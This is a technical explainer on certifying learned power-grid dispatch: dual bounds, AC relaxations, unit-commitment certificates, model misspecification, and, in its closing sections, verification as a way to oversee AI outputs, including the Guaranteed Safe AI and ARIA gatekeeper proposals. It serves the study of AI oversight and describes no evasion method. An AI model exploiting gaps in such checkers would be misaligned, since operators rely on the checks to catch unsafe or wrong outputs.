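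For price-aware training, Dvorkin and Fioretto added the dispatch problem as the network's final layer, so that training penalized price errors as well as forecast errors. On the 118-bus grid, this cut the price error by about a fifth, while the forecast error rose from 2.29 to 2.60 MWh. (They report a 24.7% reduction because they divide by the new error instead of the old one.) On three of the grids, the price error fell by less than 4%. Training also took longer, at more than six minutes per pass through the data on the 118-bus grid.

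### Getting prices fit for settlement

An operator who needs prices for settlement can solve the linear program, much as PJM does in its separate pricing run. Learning saves little time if the prices must be exact. In the New York tests, solving the linear equations took 0.04 to 0.05 seconds, while Gurobi solved the full problem in 0.11 to 0.13 seconds.

Learned prices are more useful for simulating many scenarios, and an operator can check them with the tools from the earlier sections. If a dispatch is feasible and its duality gap at the predicted prices is zero, up to rounding, the dispatch is optimal and the prices support it. A model that correctly predicts which lines are full can pass this test exactly, but one that predicts prices directly will nearly always leave some gap. The operator then knows the total lost profit but not which prices are wrong. If several sets of prices pass,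 the market needs a rule for choosing among them, such as always charging the cost of one more megawatt-hour.

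## What happens to certificates with AC physics and on/off decisions?

The certificates described so far depend on strong duality, which can fail when the model includes AC power flow or decisions to switch generators on and off. Dual variables still give valid lower bounds on the cost, but even the best of these bounds may be well below the lowest possible cost, so an operator may be unable to certify a dispatch that is optimal.

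### Why an AC solver's answer comes without a proof

Ipopt, the solver most researchers use for AC dispatch, moves from a starting point in small steps until no small feasible change lowers the cost. Its calculation does not rule out a cheaper dispatch, which may exist at quite different voltages. In Afrin and Ardakanian's tests, solver runs from different starting points ended at different costs.

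Ipopt also returns a multiplier for each constraint, but an operator cannot easily turn these multipliers into a lower bound. The DC bound has a separate term for each unknown, but AC power flow multiplies the voltages at neighboring buses together, so the terms no longer separate. The software would have to minimize a complicated function of all the voltages at once. That can be as hard as the original problem, and even finding an AC-feasible dispatch is NP-hard in the worst case.

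### Relaxing the AC equations

A relaxation avoids this difficulty by giving each product of voltages its own variable. *Activate the Dual Cones* by Rafiei and Chevalier (2026) uses the second-order-cone (SOC) relaxation, which Jabr introduced in 2006. For a line from bus i to bus j, with voltage magnitudes v and angles θ, it defines:

```
w_i  = v_i²
c_ij = v_i v_j cos(θ_i − θ_j)
s_ij = v_i v_j sin(θ_i − θ_j)

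exact:     c_ij² + s_ij² = w_i w_j
relaxed:   c_ij² + s_ij² ≤ w_i w_j
```

The power flows are linear in w, c and s, so most of the difficulty comes from the equation marked "exact". Replacing it with an inequality makes the problem convex, so every local optimum is a global one. Every real state of the grid also satisfies the inequality, so the least cost of the relaxed problem cannot be higher than the true least cost.

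Some of the extra solutions are physically impossible. On the two-bus line without resistance, sending 95 MW at nominal voltages requires s = 0.095 and c = 0.9955, and the line takes in 4.5 Mvar of reactive power at each end. The relaxation also allows c = 0.9, at which the line would take in 100 Mvar at each end while carrying the same 95 MW.

The SOC relaxation also drops the requirement that the angle differences around a loop add up to zero. In the triangle of identical lines, with 90 MW produced at A and 60 MW at C, the line from A to B carries 80 MW. If that line could carry only 70 MW, the dispatch would be infeasible. It can still be feasible in the relaxation, with 70 MW from A on the direct line and 20 MW through C, because the flows don't have to match any set of angles.

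The semidefinite relaxation (SDP) is tighter than the SOC relaxation. It puts all the products of voltages into one matrix. For an actual grid state, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues and has rank one, meaning that a single list of voltages generates every entry. The relaxation drops only the rank condition. The remaining eigenvalue condition constrains the whole grid together and implies every SOC inequality, each of which constrains only two buses. The quadratic-convex relaxation instead keeps the voltage magnitudes and angles as variables and encloses their sines, cosines and products between simpler curves. It is at least as tight as the SOC relaxation, but whether it is tighter than the semidefinite one depends on the grid.

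### Three sources of a certified gap

A dual proxy can predict dual variables for the relaxation, and the resulting bound also holds for the AC problem. The gap between the cost of an AC-feasible dispatch and this bound has three parts:

```
cost − bound  =  (cost − least AC cost)                  excess cost of the dispatch
               + (least AC cost − relaxed least cost)    slack of the relaxation
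               + (relaxed least cost − bound)            error of the predicted dual
```

None of the parts can be negative. The operator can compute only their sum, so a large gap could come from a wasteful dispatch, a loose relaxation or a bad dual prediction. Training the dual proxy can reduce only the last part.

Qiu, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Dual Conic Proxy for Semidefinite Relaxation of AC Optimal Power Flow*, measured the last two parts on five standard grids. The table shows how far each bound was below the cost of their best AC solution, as a percentage of that cost. The proxy columns include the relaxation's slack.

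| Buses | SOC, solved | SOC, predicted | SDP, solved | SDP, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.00% | 0.40% |
| 30 | 21.06% | 24.34% | 0.03% | 23.76% |
| 118 | 0.84% | 2.11% | 0.04% | 0.71% |
| 300 | 2.01% | 5.58% | 0.37% | 5.69% |
| 500 | 0.10% | 0.38% | 0.00% | 0.23% |

The solved SDP relaxation gives a lower bound within 0.4% of the AC cost on every grid, and typically about 0.03% below it. Ipopt computed those AC costs, so the bound proves that its typical solution is within about 0.03% of the global optimum.

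The SOC relaxation is nearly as good on the 14- and 500-bus grids but very loose on the 30-bus grid, where even a perfect SOC proxy could not certify an optimal dispatch to within 20%. On the 118-bus grid, the predicted SDP bound is better than the solved SOC bound, so no SOC proxy could match it.

On the 300-bus grid, nearly all of the SDP proxy's 5.69% gap comes from prediction error. The same is true on the 30-bus grid, where switching to the tighter relaxation removed 21 percentage points of slack but improved the predicted bound by only 0.6 percentage points. With a 1% tolerance, an operator could typically certify an optimal dispatch on the 14-, 118- and 500-bus grids, but not on the 30- and 300-bus grids.

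These figures assume an optimal dispatch that satisfies the AC equations. Any excess cost left after repairing a learned prediction adds to the gap.

### How the AC dual proxies work

*Dual Conic Proxies for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Qiu, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023) introduced the SOC proxy, the first learned model to give valid lower bounds for AC dispatch. As in the DC case, a network predicts some of the dual variables and fixed formulas compute the rest. The network predicts two numbers per bus and seven per line, or 37,833 for a grid of 2,869 buses. That is more than twice as many as the DC proxy predicts for a grid of 9,241 buses.

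Each line also has two dual variables, and at the optimum the other predictions determine their product. The network can therefore predict only their ratio, expressed as an angle, and a formula can give their sizes. In solved cases this angle is nearly always close to 45 degrees, so it is easy to learn. On the 14-bus grid, predicting the angle reduced the mean shortfall relative to the SOC optimum from 0.54% to 0.05% in one version of the model and from 1.17% to 0.32% in another.

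Qiu and colleagues report geometric means, which give little weight to large values and so make the bounds look better than they are. The version with a geometric mean of 0.05% had a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points and a worst case of 24.5%, so its ordinary average shortfall must be at least 1.3%. A hybrid solver like the one for DC dispatch would catch the bad cases.

The SDP proxy needs a different completion step, because its dual variables form a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. If the predicted matrix has one, the formula adds the same amount to every diagonal entry, just enough to raise the lowest eigenvalue to zero. To keep the dual variables admissible, it adds that amount to the dual variable of every bus's upper voltage limit. The bound then falls by:

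```
|lowest eigenvalue|  ×  Σ (maximum voltage)²     summed over all buses
```

With a maximum voltage of 1.1 per unit at each of 300 buses, the squared voltage limits sum to 363, so a small error in one eigenvalue can greatly lower the bound. Qiu and colleagues attribute the poor results on some grids partly to the eigenvalue condition and partly to the number of values the network has to predict. They report that the SDP proxy is several orders of magnitude faster than Mosek but give no timings. They have not yet tried it on grids larger than 500 buses.

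### Invalid bounds from conventional solvers

The completion formulas also help conventional solvers. SOC problems are numerically difficult, and a solver can return dual variables that violate the dual constraints, so the lower bound it reports may be too high. In the 2023 tests, the worst violation in Mosek's dual solutions was 1.2 per unit on the 118-bus grid and 517 per unit on the 300-bus grid. Mosek also failed to converge on 3,269 of 65,536 cases of the 300-bus grid, while a slower solver that used 128-bit arithmetic reported no numerical trouble. Applying the completion formulas to Mosek's dual variables made its bounds valid. On the 14-bus grid, the repaired bounds were at most 0.01% below the SOC optimum.

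Rafiei and Chevalier ran into the same problem with a new method for solving the SOC dual. They prove that all the dual's cone conditions hold with equality at the optimum, so one variable in each condition can be computed from the others. The formula involves a division, which causes trouble for the solver when the divisor is close to zero. They add a small constant to the divisor to help the solver, but the resulting value is no longer a valid lower bound and can exceed the relaxation's true minimum.

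A final step recomputes the eliminated variables without the constant and evaluates the bound from the limits on each unknown, much as in the DC model. On a 1,354-bus grid, this step took less than a millisecond, while finding good dual variables took 15.6 seconds with the solver Knitro. Ipopt reached its iteration limit after 83 minutes, but Rafiei and Chevalier still turned its unfinished answer into a valid bound, 18% below the SOC optimum.

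Relaxations can also limit where an optimal dispatch could be. Two different AC predictions for the same problem might both be optimal. Nair and colleagues point out that a convex relaxation can settle the question, while comparing several local solutions cannot, because the solver may have missed other optima. The software restricts the relaxation to points that cost no more than a known feasible dispatch, then computes the highest and lowest value of each output. Every global optimum must be within those ranges.

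### Unit commitment and the price-based bound

On/off decisions cause a gap even without AC physics. Suppose a single bus has 60 MW of demand for one hour and two generating units:

| | Cost of being on | Cost per MWh | Output when on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | $500 | $10 | 50 to 100 MW |
| Unit 2 | none | $30 | 0 to 100 MW |

If unit 1 is on, the cheapest option is to have it produce all 60 MW, which costs 500 + 60 × 10 = $1,100. If unit 1 is off, unit 2 has to produce everything, which costs $1,800. The optimum is therefore $1,100.

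The earlier method of trial prices still gives a lower bound. At a price λ, each unit chooses whatever minimizes its own cost minus its revenue, and unit 1 may also choose to stay off:

```
bound = 60 λ + min( 0,  500 + min (10 − λ) p_1  over 50 ≤ p_1 ≤ 100 )
             + min (30 − λ) p_2  over 0 ≤ p_2 ≤ 100
```

The best price, $15, gives a bound of only $900. At $14 the bound is $840, and at $16 it is $860. The schedule is optimal, but the remaining gap is still $200, or 22% of the bound.

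The gap arises because there is no price at which 60 MW is unit 1's most profitable output. Its average cost at full output is $15 a megawatt-hour. Below that price it does best by staying off, and above it by producing 100 MW. The $900 bound is the cost of an impossible schedule in which unit 1 is 60% on, paying 60% of the $500 and producing 60 MW. At a price of $15, unit 1 would earn $900 for following the real schedule and spend $1,100, so the gap again equals the lost profit.

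Wang, Hesamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Eliminating Paradoxical Orders in European Day-Ahead Electricity Markets*, close this gap by combining a price with a penalty for departing from the schedule. In the example, a price of $15 and a penalty of $5 per megawatt-hour are enough. A unit with a scheduled output of q\* that actually produces q would receive:

```
15 q + 5 q* − 5 |q − q*|
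```

Unit 1 would receive $1,200 for producing its scheduled 60 MW and could not earn a higher profit by doing anything else. The corresponding lower bound is $1,100.

However, this bound is a poor certificate because it is hard to check. Calculating it means minimizing the total cost plus a penalty on any mismatch between total supply and demand. The penalty depends on all the units together, so the calculation no longer splits into one small problem per unit. Checking the bound therefore requires solving another problem with on/off decisions.

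### A tree as a certificate

A simpler way to close the gap is to split the problem in two. If unit 1 is on, the $500 applies, and a price of $10 gives a lower bound of $600 + $500 = $1,100. If unit 1 is off, a price of $30 gives a lower bound of $1,800. Every schedule belongs to one of these cases, so none can cost less than $1,100. The certificate consists of the split and one price for each case.

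A solver for unit commitment builds such certificates by branch and bound, which neural network verifiers also use. It splits the possible schedules into smaller and smaller cases until each case either has a lower bound above the best known cost or contains no feasible schedule. These final cases are the leaves of a tree, and together they cover every schedule.

Search trees can grow exponentially with the number of on/off decisions. Ten units over 24 hours have 240 such decisions and about 1.8 × 10⁷² combinations. A good solver rules out most combinations in large groups, but on some problems it can't do this by splitting on one unit at a time. Suppose 41 units each produce exactly 2 MW or nothing, and demand is exactly 41 MW. No schedule works, because the total output in MW is always even. But if the relaxation lets units be partly on, it remains feasible until at least 21 units are fixed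 on or at least 21 are fixed off. Every branch therefore needs at least 21 splits, so the tree has at least 2²¹ leaves, or about 2.1 million.

A different kind of step, called a cutting plane, proves the same thing almost immediately. The number of units that are on would have to be 20.5. Because it must be a whole number, it would have to be both at least 21 and at most 20, which is impossible. Solvers use many cutting planes, and they often make the tree much smaller.

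No known kind of optimality proof is always short for problems with on/off decisions. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016), in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, note that integer programs may not have certificates of polynomial size. Under the DC model, it is still easy to test whether a proposed schedule is feasible, so on/off decisions widen the gap in difficulty between checking that a schedule works and checking that it is the cheapest.

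### Machine-checkable certificates

Solvers rarely output their trees, and a program that could interpret everything a modern solver does would be very complicated. Cheung and colleagues therefore designed VIPR, a certificate format that records the tree as a list of statements, each of which follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) groups these rules into three kinds: adding up multiples of constraints, rounding, and combining cases.

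In a simplified notation, a certificate for the two-unit example could look like this, where u is 1 if unit 1 is on and 0 if it is off:

```
given     C1: p_1 + p_2 = 60      C2: 100 u − p_1 ≥ 0      C3: p_2 ≥ 0
          cost = 500 u + 10 p_1 + 30 p_2

assume    A1: u ≥ 1
derive    D1: cost ≥ 1,100     500 × A1 + 10 × C1 + 20 × C3
assume    A2: u ≤ 0
derive    D2: cost ≥ 1,800     30 × C1 + 20 × C2 − 1,500 × A2
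combine   D3: cost ≥ 1,100     D1 and D2, because A1 or A2 must hold
```

A checker reads the list from top to bottom and needs no information about power plants or how the solver works. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) proves that if a valid certificate claims a lower and an upper limit on the least cost, the problem has a feasible solution with a cost in that range, and the least cost is also in the range. A certificate can therefore prove that a schedule's cost is within 1% of the lowest possible without proving that the schedule is optimal.

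Cheung and colleagues tested the format on 107 problems, using a version of SCIP that works in exact arithmetic. On 39 of the easier problems, solving took 23 seconds on average without certificates and 48 seconds with them. Part of the increase came from a restriction on how the certificate-producing version could compute its bounds. Removing unnecessary steps and compressing the certificates reduced their average size from 77 megabytes to 10. Checking a certificate took 11.5 seconds, about a quarter of the time it took to solve the problem and write the certificate.

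The averages leave out the largest certificates. On 17 of the 107 problems, the solver stopped because the file reached 10 gigabytes. One of these files shrank to 8 kilobytes because the first bound was enough to prove the answer, and the solver had built the rest of the tree only to find a good solution.

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes the first public release of SCIP with an exact solving mode, which can also write VIPR certificates.

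### When checking takes longer than solving

VeriPB is a similar system for problems in which every variable is a yes/no decision. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) added VeriPB proofs to a solver that looks for the true/false values satisfying as many conditions as possible. Writing the proof added 19% to the median solving time, but checking it took a median of 43 times as long as solving. Of 695 proofs, the checker confirmed 485 and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

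*Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports a median checking time of about six times the solving time. The developers of both systems say they did not try to make checking fast. VIPR's ratio may also be better partly because the exact solver it was tested with was slow. If a day-ahead problem took 10 minutes to solve, a check would take two or three minutes at VIPR's ratio and about seven hours at 43 times the solving time.

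In the hitting-set experiments, the proofs also exposed errors in runs that the solvers had reported as successful. Gurobi wrongly reported finding an optimal answer nine times, on four problems, and the exact version of SCIP gave four wrong results.

A certificate applies only to the problem in the file. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) warns that a programming error can make this differ from the problem the user intended. It therefore adds a second checker, written in a proof assistant, to confirm that the file contains the right problem. In unit commitment, a modeler might remove duplicate schedules from the search by adding a rule that, of two units that look identical, the second may run only if the first does. The rule would be unsafe if the units differed in a way the modeler had overlooked, and a certificate for the restricted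 problem would not reveal the mistake. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) acknowledges that its own proofs don't cover the argument for a similar rule.

AI systems that rewrite optimization models make this a more common concern. *RPX* (2026) addresses it with certificates that relate an original integer program to a version rewritten by an AI agent. Nobody has yet formally verified the RPX checker.

### Learned bounds for integer problems

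A neural network can also predict prices for a problem with on/off decisions. Klamkin and colleagues cite two examples, Parjadis and colleagues (2023) and Demelas and colleagues (2024). But in the two-unit example, even a perfect prediction gives a bound of only $900, because the gap comes from the problem rather than the network.

Predicted prices could be more useful inside a search tree. Suppose a network predicts a price of $11 for the case with unit 1 on and $25 for the case with it off. The bounds are then $1,060 and $1,500, so no schedule costs less than $1,060, and the $1,100 schedule is proven to be within 3.8% of the optimum. The price for the second case can be very inaccurate, because any price from about $18.40 to $47.50 is enough to prove that switching unit 1 off cannot beat $1,100. The earlier work on splitting a network's nodes into two groups also uses learned bounds to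 discard branches.

Not every method with "certificate" in its name proves that a solution is optimal. Chen, Zhang and Qian (2026), in *Neural Certificate Pricing for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, train a network to predict adjustments to a problem's costs. A fixed calculation then uses the adjusted costs to find a solution, and training rewards solutions with a low original cost. When the calculation meets its consistency conditions, the certificate proves that the result is either feasible or an average of feasible solutions, which gives an upper limit on the least cost. In the two-unit example, such a certificate would show that $1,100 is achievable, but not that it is the least cost.

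The method does find good solutions quickly. One test was to assign tasks to machines of limited capacity at the lowest cost. The network narrowed the choice to three machines per task, and a conventional solver had up to five seconds to complete the assignment. The solutions were on average 0.017% above the known optimum, and 52 of 60 were optimal. The best competing neural method found 54 optima but took 28 seconds per problem, compared with 0.12 seconds for this method.

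A user who didn't already know the optimum could not have told which 52 answers were optimal. This matters more on harder problems. In another test, the learned method had to choose the most valuable set of nodes in a network with no two linked. On one collection of networks, it averaged 98% of the best value but found the best set in only 39 of 196 cases. Getting proven answers took little time, as Gurobi solved these cases in 32 milliseconds on average, compared with 2 milliseconds for the learned method. Chen, Zhang and Qian did not test the method on unit commitment.

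### The gaps that operators accept

Operators stop the solver when the gap falls below a stated tolerance or time runs out, and use the best day-ahead schedule found so far, without waiting for proof that it is exactly optimal. Even researchers who test solvers allow a small gap. Hojny and colleagues, for example, count a nonlinear problem as solved once the gap is 0.01%. If a schedule costs $50 million a day, a 0.1% gap means the operator could be overspending by up to $50,000 a day.

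Accepting a gap can make the certificate much smaller, especially on a large system. Suppose the example had 11 copies of unit 1 and 660 MW of demand. The cheapest schedule runs seven of them and costs 7 × 500 + 660 × 10 = $10,100. A price of $15 gives a bound of $9,900. The gap is still $200, because only one unit needs to run below full output, but it is now 2% of the bound instead of 22%. With a tolerance of 3%, a single price would certify this schedule without a tree, but with a tolerance of 1%, the solver would have to split cases. Real units also have start-up times and limits on how fast they can change output, and they share transmission limits, so their gaps may not shrink as neatly.

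## What does the grid case show about trusting AI outputs by checking them?

The hybrid solver for DC dispatch accepts a neural network's answer only when a short calculation proves that its cost is within a chosen tolerance, so nobody has to trust the network. Outside power grids, too, an untrusted program can propose an answer that a smaller, trusted program accepts or rejects. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes, which is practically impossible, although checking a claimed answer takes a split second. Cook argues that an unreliable AI system is acceptable when checking its answers is far easier than producing them.

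### Small checkers and what they need

A certifying algorithm returns each answer with evidence that it is correct. For example, a program might try to sort a network's nodes into two groups so that every link joins nodes from different groups. If this is possible, the program returns the groups, and anyone can check each link. If it is impossible, the program returns a loop with an odd number of links, such as the triangle of buses A, B and C. The groups would have to alternate around the loop, which can't happen with an odd number of links. A linear programming solver works the same way when it returns dual variables with an optimal dispatch, or a Farkas certificate when no dispatch is feasible.

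The checker should be as simple as possible. *Trusting the Verifier*, from TPTP, a project that collects test problems for theorem-proving software, recommends a weak trusted system that confirms only small steps, because a weaker system is easier to trust. It also ranks finding every fault above avoiding false alarms. The dispatch checks fit this advice well because they use only multiplications and comparisons, and they can raise false alarms but never pass a dispatch outside the tolerance.

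Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees of this kind for much more general AI systems. Their framework has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model. For a dispatch, the grid's equations and data are the world model, the limits are the specification, and the feasibility check is the verifier.

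The guarantee does not depend on how anyone built or trained the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer it to testing because test results apply only to inputs that resemble the tested ones.

Dispatch is an easy case for this framework. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which covers everything humans might want in every context. Limits on lines and generators belong at level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to state formally. To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm, then model what happens to people who follow the advice.

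The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five helpful properties:

- people agree on what a good answer is
- checking takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the check closely tracks the real quality of the answer
- the check gives a score that ranks answers

DC dispatch has at least four of these. The duality gap provides the score. The close match with real quality is less certain, because the check measures quality in a model of the grid.

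Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition. Computing the PTDF table once for each network layout and training a dual proxy are both preparation of this kind. AI remains harder to train for tasks without such a check, so Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much more capable at verifiable tasks than at others.

### Which questions a checker can settle

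The operator's questions about a dispatch differ greatly in what it takes to check the answer.

| Question | What the checker needs | The check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dispatch feasible in the DC model? | The dispatch alone | About 10 milliseconds on the 9,241-bus grid |
| Is a complete AC state feasible? | The state alone | Even less arithmetic |
| Is the cost near the minimum in the DC model? | Dual variables | About another 10 milliseconds |
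| Is an AC dispatch near the cheapest? | Dual variables of a relaxation | Fast, but sometimes inconclusive |
| Is a unit commitment schedule near the cheapest? | One set of prices, or a search tree | Can take longer than solving |
| Does the model match the real grid? | Measurements of the grid | No proof inside the model can settle it |

It is harder to check that a dispatch has the lowest cost than to check that it is feasible, because the cost claim compares it with every other feasible dispatch. Strong duality reduces this check to a short calculation when the problem is linear, but no such theorem covers AC physics or on/off decisions in general. Many individual cases still have short proofs, especially if the operator accepts a small gap between the dispatch's cost and a proven lower bound.

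### Is checking generally easier than generating?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that answers are generally easy to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that this is the main disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. If checking were generally easy, people could safely delegate most kinds of work to others, including AI systems, because they would notice bad results.

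Checking an answer is clearly harder than producing one in some cases. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell for every possible program whether it stops. A contractor can hide a security flaw in one line of code, while the reviewer has to rule out flaws in every line. Wei gives the more everyday example of a new diet, which takes one sentence to propose but years to test for benefits. The familiar examples where checking is easier, such as sudoku and factoring, come from a class of problems that computer scientists define by how quickly solutions can be checked, so they provide little evidence about problems outside that class.

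A checker doesn't have to recognize every good answer. For example, a customer who wants a program that stops can refuse any program that comes without an easy-to-follow proof that it stops. The hybrid solver applies the same rule to dispatches, and it rejects some good ones because their proofs are too weak. This policy is safe, but it is useful only if enough good answers come with good proofs, and AC relaxations cannot always provide them.

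Another alignment researcher, Jan Leike, replies in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people struggle to find all the bugs in a large AI-written program, but that checking a possible bug flagged by a second model is much easier than finding it. For dispatch, the second model would look for a cheaper feasible dispatch. If it finds one, simple arithmetic confirms that the first proposal was not optimal. If it finds nothing, the operator has less assurance than a dual bound would give.

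Neither reply helps with a property that the check leaves out. Optimization makes this worse. If the model overstates the capacity of a line to a cheap generator, the cheapest dispatch will tend to use capacity that doesn't exist. An ordinary solver will do this without any intention to deceive, and so will a neural network trained to lower cost in the same model.

### When the model of the grid is wrong

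Suppose hot weather lowers the safe limit of the two-bus line from 100 to 60 MW, but the operator's data still list 100. The dispatch of 100 and 50 MW passes the feasibility check, and with dual variables of 20 and 50 its duality gap is zero. The proof of optimality is correct for the 100 MW limit in the data, but the dispatch overloads the actual line by 40 MW.

Errors in how readily a line conducts are less obvious because they change the flows on other lines too. In the triangle of identical lines, with 90 MW from A and 60 MW from C, the model gives a flow of 80 MW from A to B. If that line's reactance is 20% lower than the model assumes, more power flows through it, 85.7 MW in total. With a limit of 83 MW, the dispatch would pass the check and the line would overheat.

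Dalrymple and colleagues show how to adjust a guarantee for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε in each period, a proof that covers n periods holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the 288 dispatches in a day, this lower bound is about 75% if ε is one in a thousand and about 97% if ε is one in ten thousand.

In *Trust-Calibrated Certified Repair for Physics-Constrained Decisions under Localized Model Misspecification*, Wang (2026) measured how often such errors make a feasibility check give the wrong answer. One test used a 73-bus grid with 120 lines. Wang calculated the true limits of the exposed lines from hourly weather in Phoenix, using the industry's standard formula for conductor heating. In hot, still and sunny hours, these lines could carry only about 50% to 60% of their assumed limits. A second test used six other transmission grids,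 with errors in a small part of the line data. The table shows the share of decisions that were feasible on the true grid.

| Method | 73-bus grid | Six other grids |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimization with the wrong model | not reported | 48.1% |
| Repair with the wrong model | 89% | 53.1% |
| Repair with the best single margin on every limit | 91% | 86.9% |
| Wang's method | 98% | 97.9% |
| Repair with the true model | 100% | 100% |

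On the six grids, exact optimization satisfied every constraint in the operator's model, but more than half of the results broke a limit on the true grid. A more accurate learned proxy would not help, because it would only come closer to the same wrong answer. Wang tested stressed or congested cases, so these figures don't show how often real dispatches fail.

Wang's method starts by comparing measurements with the model's predictions. It flags a component if the differences are too large to be meter noise, using a statistical procedure that limits the share of false alarms. For each flagged component, it combines the old value with a new estimate from the measurements and adds a safety margin:

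```
t          =  1 − σ² / (estimate − old value)²       but not below 0
corrected  =  old value + t × (estimate − old value)
margin     =  z × (1 − t) × |estimate − old value|
```

Here σ is the standard error of the new estimate, and z depends on the risk the operator accepts. The software then finds the cheapest change to the dispatch that satisfies the corrected limits. A repair took 43 to 46 milliseconds, compared with 41 for an ordinary one. Because the method tightens only the limits that there is reason to doubt, it can be much cheaper than a margin on every line. In a transmission test, Wang's method added 4.1% to the cost of repair, compared with 30.2% for the best single margin.

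The margin can still be too small. Suppose the data give the two-bus line a limit of 100 MW, while measurements suggest 60 MW with a standard error of 5 MW. Then t is 0.984, the corrected limit is 60.6 MW, and the margin at a risk of 5% is only 1.0 MW. The operator could load the line to 59.6 MW, but the true limit would be below that almost half the time. Wang's guarantee for the true grid assumes that the margins cover the remaining error, and this formula does not ensure that they do. The correction is still a large improvement, because the overload would usually be a few megawatts instead of 40.

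The reported costs on the 73-bus grid are also hard to interpret. Wang's method cost 1.7% less than repair with the true model, but a feasible repair cannot cost less than the cheapest feasible one. The average presumably includes cases where the method broke a limit or found no answer.

Detecting some errors also requires more than flow measurements. The flow on a line doesn't depend on the line's limit, so an operator who suspects the limit is wrong needs weather or conductor temperature data to check it.

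### What a steady-state model leaves out

The AC model would be incomplete even with perfect data, because it describes a steady state and many blackout risks arise in the seconds after a fault. If a large power plant fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall, and it falls faster when less heavy machinery is spinning in step with the grid. A dispatch that relies on steam turbines and one that relies on solar farms can therefore have the same flows and costs but respond very differently, and none of the checks described so far would distinguish them. Operators can represent some of this risk with an extra constraint, such as a minimum amount of spinning machinery, which a checker can then test.

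Stability can also have certificates. A pendulum with friction always loses energy, so it must come to rest, and anyone can confirm this without calculating its path. A Lyapunov function is a function that plays the role of energy in such an argument. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, expects that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, and proposes training a second network to serve as a Lyapunov function. Checking such a function is much easier than finding one, and as with dual variables, a small trusted program does the checking.

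The checker still needs a correct description of how the grid behaves, including how people and equipment respond. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees are still difficult to build. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include uncertainty explicitly. For instance, the verifier can require a dispatch to be safe for every demand within a range, without predicting what consumers will do. They add that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them visible.

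People also have to decide what the checker should test. Keles makes this point about software by asking whether two people would write exactly the same tests for a system. Two grid operators could similarly disagree about the penalty for an overloaded line, so the same dispatch could pass one operator's cost check and fail the other's.

### ARIA's plans for the grid

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to demonstrate this approach in practice through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits, and gives balancing electricity grids as an example. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first phase of applications and planned £8.4 million for a second.

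Nine teams, including one working on the grid, took part in the first phase, according to University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* explains that Great Britain will soon have millions more electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, too many to dispatch centrally. Many small learned controllers could coordinate these devices, but grid operators have not adopted them because the controllers lack safety guarantees.

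The SAGEflex team planned a set of test problems and a software platform that would eventually work with ARIA's gatekeeper. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two results from 2026. One is a training method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits. The other uses AI data centers to support the grid's frequency by adjusting how much power their processors draw. Both are control methods, and the list does not yet include a safety certificate.

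ARIA has since moved away from physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says AI had advanced faster than expected. The agency stopped funding the development of its own specialized AI and broadened its verification tools to cover software, hardware and other areas. It later cancelled the second phase of physical applications, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and now funds eight cybersecurity projects instead. The first-phase projects can run to their scheduled end.

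Ammann, who now directs the programme, still listed energy dispatch as a possible application in May 2026, but the programme ends in 2027. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA's stated reasons for changing direction concern the pace of AI and the urgency of cybersecurity, so the change is not evidence that checking fails on grids.

The new focus could still help grids. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Power grids now use the internet to send data that once travelled on dedicated wires, and a dispatch check can't be relied on if an attacker can change the line limits it uses.

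### What an operator needs in order to reject an answer

A check protects the grid only if the operator can act when an output fails it. For physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers all three together. In the dispatch case, the learned proxy is the main controller and a conventional solver is the backup.

The backup solver has to be fast enough for the task. It can easily finish a single DC dispatch within the five-minute cycle, but AC physics leaves less time to spare, and large simulations are the most likely to run out of time. Solving all 240,000 cases in the batch for the 9,241-bus grid takes 711 seconds, so an operator who needs the results within a minute can send the solver at most about 8% of them. The operator also needs enough backup capacity for a storm or a heat wave, when many predictions can fail at once.

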